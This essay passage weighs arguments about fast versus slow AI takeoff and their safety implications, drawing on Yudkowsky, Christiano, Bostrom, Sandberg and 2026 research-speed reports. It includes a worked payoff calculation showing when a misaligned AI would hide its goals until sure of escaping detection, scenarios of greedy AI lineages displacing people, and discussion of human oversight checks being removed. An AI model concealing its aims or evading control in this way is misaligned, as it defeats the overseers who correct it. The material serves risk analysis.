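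This is close to a pure speed argument. If a government expects a rival's AI to take control within a week of reaching human level, it can't wait to find out whether the AI's goals are good. It has to attack the project beforehand or accept whatever happens. If it expects the AI to take ten years, it can send inspectors and negotiate. A war could happen even if the AI's goals were excellent, so the damage would count towards *A*, the expected harm when the system is aligned. But the damage depends on how fast people believe the takeoff will be, so a slow takeoff that everyone expected to be fast could provoke the same war.

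Some of the disagreement was about values. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, thought Hanson cared more about the total amount of well-being in the world and Yudkowsky more about the average. Someone who wants as many satisfied minds as possible has less reason to fear fierce competition in the future, provided the competitors enjoy their lives.

### Bostrom, Christiano and the years before superintelligence

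Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. He also thought that a faster takeoff would make it more likely that one project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. A slow takeoff would let governments and researchers respond as events unfolded. In a fast takeoff, people would barely have time to think, so the outcome would depend on what they had prepared in advance.

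That last point is about speed, but the catastrophe in Bostrom's main scenario comes from a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Speed raises *M*, the harm from misalignment, by letting one system win before anybody can correct it. Bostrom also thought that a single winner with good goals could prevent dangerous races.

In 2018 Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be slow, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI, and the weaker AI would already be transforming the world. A "slow" takeoff here means that AI has large effects earlier than in a fast one.

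Christiano expected people to realise how important AI was well before any catastrophe, which would give them a chance to try out safety methods and make policy. But he thought they might have only a few years, and could easily fail if they hadn't prepared. He wrote that neither scenario was easier in every way, because some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this at length in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that powerful inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it started working, but an almost self-sustaining reactor has little practical use. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone in three seconds.

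In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had already answered the example of chimpanzees. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change could improve that skill hugely. But AI companies are trying to make AI useful, and should find most of the easy improvements as they go along. Yudkowsky replied that this argument showed only that AI might develop differently, and was no reason to assume its effects would grow smoothly.

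Scott Alexander's account of the exchange, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), shows how the same progress can look both smooth and sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it, but when it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. People would have had very little warning, even though the growth rate never changed.

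According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He therefore considered a slow takeoff more likely, but had good reason to take a fast one seriously.

### Would a slow takeoff be safer?

The usual case for slowness has several parts, and some of them have little to do with the speed argument.

**Warning signs** are the most familiar reason to think a slow takeoff would be safer. Alexander writes that in a slow takeoff people would see a frightening transformation coming before the situation became desperate. Yudkowsky objects that an AI with bad goals has a reason to hide them. If it could conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it would expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave well and wait to act until it was sure of concealing everything.

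Some invented payoffs make the point clearer. Say a misaligned AI gains 1 by acting against its operators undetected and loses 50 if they catch it. If it has a probability *q* of escaping detection, its expected gain is

*q* − 50 × (1 − *q*)

This comes to −1.55 at *q* = 0.95 and +0.49 at *q* = 0.99. The AI becomes only slightly better at hiding, but its behaviour changes completely. Its operators would see no small rebellions beforehand and might take its caution as proof of good character.

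The objection doesn't apply to an aligned AI, which would have no reason to hide and could even help people look for signs of trouble. The warnings would then be about side effects, as when the crash of May 2010 revealed a weakness in the stock market and regulators introduced circuit breakers within months. Warning signs are therefore more reliable when the AI is aligned, although people then have less to fear.

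People may also see a warning and do very little. Yudkowsky's example was the Covid pandemic, when governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

**Trial and error on weaker systems** would mainly help researchers get the goals right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argued that current safety research is short-sighted because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times as valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and there might be hundreds of times more safety work than before.

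Those are guesses. Companies tend to correct the faults they can see, so if a company keeps retraining a model until it passes every test, the faults that remain will be the ones the tests miss. More years of testing help only if the tests improve too. An aligned system benefits less from testing, but trials can still reveal mistakes that good intentions don't prevent. A hospital might discover, for example, that doctors stop checking an excellent diagnostic system after a few months.

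Whatever an AI's goals are, people need time to pass laws, retrain workers and decide which changes they will accept. But even if takeoff is slow in the laboratory, politicians may not see gradual, obvious changes they can respond to. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulation can delay useful applications without delaying dangerous ones. He wrote that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. AI might become extremely capable while ordinary life still looked much the same, and governments would then miss the years they were supposed to spend preparing.

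Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought a slow takeoff was less likely to produce a single winner. Competitors would have time to catch up, and the first developer would probably license copies of its AI. This would preserve more of the existing balance of power. It would also make the world less vulnerable to one faulty system, or to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. They were unsure whether many winners would be better overall. If the leading AI is aligned, spreading power protects people against its mistakes and gives them more say, but it also gives power to systems that may not be aligned.

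Another benefit comes from using AI before the most dangerous period. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if today's models have time to spread through the economy, they could improve government decisions and leave the world better prepared for an intelligence explosion. They could also spread misinformation and help more people make biological weapons. The essay judges that the benefits outweigh these harms, but a single malicious user could cause some of them, while better government requires officials to change how they work.

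| Argument for a slow takeoff | Who makes it | Does it hold if the AI is aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| People see warning signs | Christiano; *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* | Yes, for side effects, and the AI won't hide them |
| Researchers learn from weaker systems | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Partly, since most of the benefit is in correcting goals |
| Many more people work on safety | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Partly, for the same reason |
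| Governments have time to act | Christiano; *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* | Yes |
| No single project wins everything | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Partly, but other winners may be misaligned |
| Rivals have less reason to attack first | Hanson, by implication | Yes, if they can't verify its goals |
| Society learns to use AI beforehand | *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* | Yes, if people adapt in time |

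The speed argument holds up best in the rows about governments, rivals and learning to use AI. The arguments in the other rows would be much weaker if somebody found a reliable way to align AI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended trying to make takeoff slower while aiming present safety research at the fast case, because today's work may be most of the safety research ever done if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, thousands of people will work on the problem later, so one researcher today adds little.

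Safety researchers had warned against AI that copies the brain, because its workings would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that this could be a reason to prefer it, since an AI that nobody understands may also have trouble understanding itself, and so may improve more slowly. The advantage would disappear if the AI found another way to improve, and its makers would be left with a rapidly improving system that they couldn't inspect.

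### More projects, more chances to fail

A slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, so more of them have to get alignment right. If ten projects each have an independent 90% chance of building an aligned AI, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With a single winner, it would be 90%. The calculation may be too optimistic if the projects hurry because they are racing. It is too pessimistic if nine aligned systems can contain the tenth, which depends on whether attack is easier than defence. One bad system may be enough to kill everyone if it can release an unstoppable virus.

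In a slow takeoff, an aligned AI may also have to compete for years against systems that accept fewer restrictions. If its safeguards make it lose 10% of its output each year and the systems reinvest their output, it can fall far behind. A system whose resources double every year would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, while one that grew by 80% a year would be 357 times as large.

### Slow at first, fast in the end

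The forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* predicts that, even under generous assumptions, most biological humans will die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years, and it treats 80 as far too optimistic. It assumes that superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice, experiments on weaker systems teach people a lot, defensive technology stops sudden takeovers, and the Earth is a protected zone. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and no authority is strong enough to control everyone.

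The reasoning resembles Leitl's. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. At least one lineage will want to take as many resources as it can, and its descendants will inherit that preference. While the solar system has plenty of unused material, every lineage can grow without fighting. Once the material runs out, the lineages that took the most will displace the others, including the nice ones.

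A rare lineage can catch up quickly. Suppose one AI in a million belongs to a greedy lineage that quadruples its resources every year while all the others double theirs. The lineage's resources then double each year relative to everyone else's. Since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million, it would match all the others combined in about 20 years.

The post also explains why even the nice AIs might treat people badly. Its author describes playing Factorio, a video game in which a stranded traveller has to build an industrial economy to get home. The author tried not to harm the native creatures but could find oil only in the middle of one of their colonies. After a long search for another field, the author kept thinking how convenient it would be if the colony weren't there. The post compares slow people to plants, which a fast builder is always tempted to clear away.

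So a slow takeoff may only postpone the speed gap. If AIs eventually think a thousand times faster than people, the gap will be about the same whether they took a week or twenty years to get there. People would have more time to agree on protections, but those protections would have to keep working after AIs had become faster than people. According to the post, a coalition of caring superintelligences could solve the problem, but if it waited even a year, the other superintelligences might have gone through hundreds or thousands of subjective years of change.

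This still doesn't show that speed alone kills people. Even according to the post, a well-aligned AI could change itself to stop feeling tempted. The deaths happen only if some systems have worse goals, so they belong on the misaligned side of the calculation. The speed gap makes those systems much harder for people to resist.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a less violent way for people to lose control, one that doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, organisations will need people less, and competitors will overtake the ones that keep people in charge out of loyalty. A state that collects nearly all its taxes from automated companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its voters.

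Each AI in this story might do what its owner wanted and still not be aligned in the sense used here, which includes the other people it affects. The erosion could also take decades. A slow takeoff may even make the erosion harder to resist, because every step looks like an ordinary business decision, with no obvious moment to object. A faster takeoff would leave less time to strengthen people's legal rights before they lost their bargaining power.

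One commenter on the forum post defended muddling through. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen steam-powered mills, ships and trains, but not everything that followed, and trying to plan the whole course could have made things worse. The post also reports Hanson's objection that preventing such a future would take an authority strong enough to police everyone indefinitely, and that this authority might block good changes along with bad ones. The author agrees that the authority would need enormous power but hasn't seen a safe plan that avoids it.

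The commenter is probably right that nobody can plan the whole thing, but the comparison with steam is less reassuring than it sounds. Britain's first effective factory act came in 1833, about 60 years after the first water-powered cotton mills. People could manage without a plan partly because they had decades to notice the damage and the factories still couldn't run without them. If an economy of AIs ran a thousand times as fast, 60 years of its history would take about three weeks.

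### Are early singularities softer?

If slowness is desirable, starting early might be the way to get it. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) described an argument he and the researcher Carl Shulman had just presented at a conference. Computing hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence hadn't improved nearly as much. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights that nobody could hurry. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand people working for ten, because some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones.

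If the necessary insights come early, the first human-level AI will need about the best computer its makers can afford. They won't have the hardware to run many copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as the supply of computers grows. If the insights come late, there will be a hardware overhang, with enough computers already available to run many copies, and the explosion can be sudden. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that it was hard to argue consistently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

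Suppose the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, and the insights arrive 20 years after one human-level AI has become affordable. The same budget would then pay for

2^(20/2) = 1,024 copies

Sandberg thought a sudden transition was dangerous because societies would be unprepared, people would have little time to make the AIs docile, and the large gains from moving first would tempt them to neglect safety. Lack of preparation could cause harm even if the AIs were aligned, while the other two dangers are about misalignment.

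His possible remedies were to develop AI or brain emulation sooner, or to slow hardware progress, though he doubted that anyone would want to slow hardware. Preparing for a late breakthrough would also be hard, because after decades of disappointment few people would pay for protection against it.

Modern AI has weakened the claim that an early start would be soft, because training a large model now takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as running the finished model. A company that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in three months could therefore use the same chips to produce about 30 trillion tokens over the next three months. If a human-level AI worker needed 10 tokens a second around the clock, that would be enough for about 380,000 workers.

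The number of tokens a worker would need is made up, and a real company would have to keep many of its chips for customers and further training. But even an early human-level AI might arrive with enough hardware to run a very large workforce. A later one could cause an even sharper takeoff, so Sandberg and Shulman may be right that an earlier arrival would be softer, but they may overestimate how soft it would be.

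### What the 2026 evidence says about speed

Disagreements about AI risk still depend heavily on forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse guests' arguments on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and 82% of the pairings they compared between the two sides were contradictory. The guests disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, and much less about values.

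The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. These questions are connected because people can recover from many mistakes if they have time.

AI companies can now measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but their results differ. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

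Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Then in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

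These reports are easier to reconcile than they look, because writing code is only one part of research. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, one step after another, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 26%, research goes only 1.35 times as fast, even if AI does its part instantly. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude led, which may not be the share of time it saved. But it shows how a company could produce 45 times as much code without making discoveries anywhere near 45 times as fast.

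| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The table also shows how steady automation could produce a sudden takeoff. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. This supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress can have abrupt effects, although Christiano could reply that people would have had plenty of warning by the time AI was doing 90% of the research.

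The last few per cent of the work may be the part people most need to keep doing. If a company automates everything except deciding what to build and checking that it is safe, those two tasks will limit its speed. It would then gain the most speed by taking people out of the decisions. That would be a loss even with an aligned AI, because people would have less chance to catch its mistakes or reject its proposals.

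### Waiting for the experiment

Faster research on AI might still not change the physical world quickly. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence helps a scientist choose which ideas to test but can't shorten the tests. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, after others had built a machine that could detect it.

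In Luuk's model, an agent of intelligence β picks a productive idea with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction r of all the ideas are productive, its chance of success with each test is

β + (1 − β) × r

If r = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If each agent needs 20 successes, one after another, and each test takes a month, the smarter agent will finish in about 22 months and the other in about 105. If each test takes an hour on a computer, the smarter agent will finish in about 22 hours.

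Luuk's simulations show the same contrast. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, but only 9.4 in the digital one, where each test took a hundredth as long. This suggests that an AI could become superhuman in days and still need years to develop new medicines or factories.

The model proves less about superintelligence in general. The smarter agent's advantage can't exceed the ratio between the two values of β, but nobody knows what that ratio would be for a person and a superintelligence. If the values were 0.9 and 0.0009, the limit would be 1,000. The model also leaves out the possibility that a smarter agent could design better tests. Somebody looking for one right answer among 1,000 might need hundreds of tests if each checks a single answer, but only ten if each rules out half of the remaining answers. Luuk acknowledges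 that the model omits competitive races, the combining of earlier results, and discoveries made by reasoning alone.

If Luuk is broadly right, slow experiments protect people from sudden physical change whatever the AI's goals are. They give much less protection in finance, software and the media, where an AI can try something, see the result and try again in seconds. The speed argument is therefore most convincing for activities that people have already moved onto computers.

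Luuk proposes putting delays back into those areas by "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval for important actions. Adding such checks in the digital simulation cut the advantage of a superintelligent agent over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. The checks slow an aligned system as much as a misaligned one, and they delay a faster system proportionally more. If approval takes ten days, a job that used to take 100 days will take 110, but a job that an AI could finish in one day will take 11. The company with the faster AI will therefore be much keener to remove the approval.
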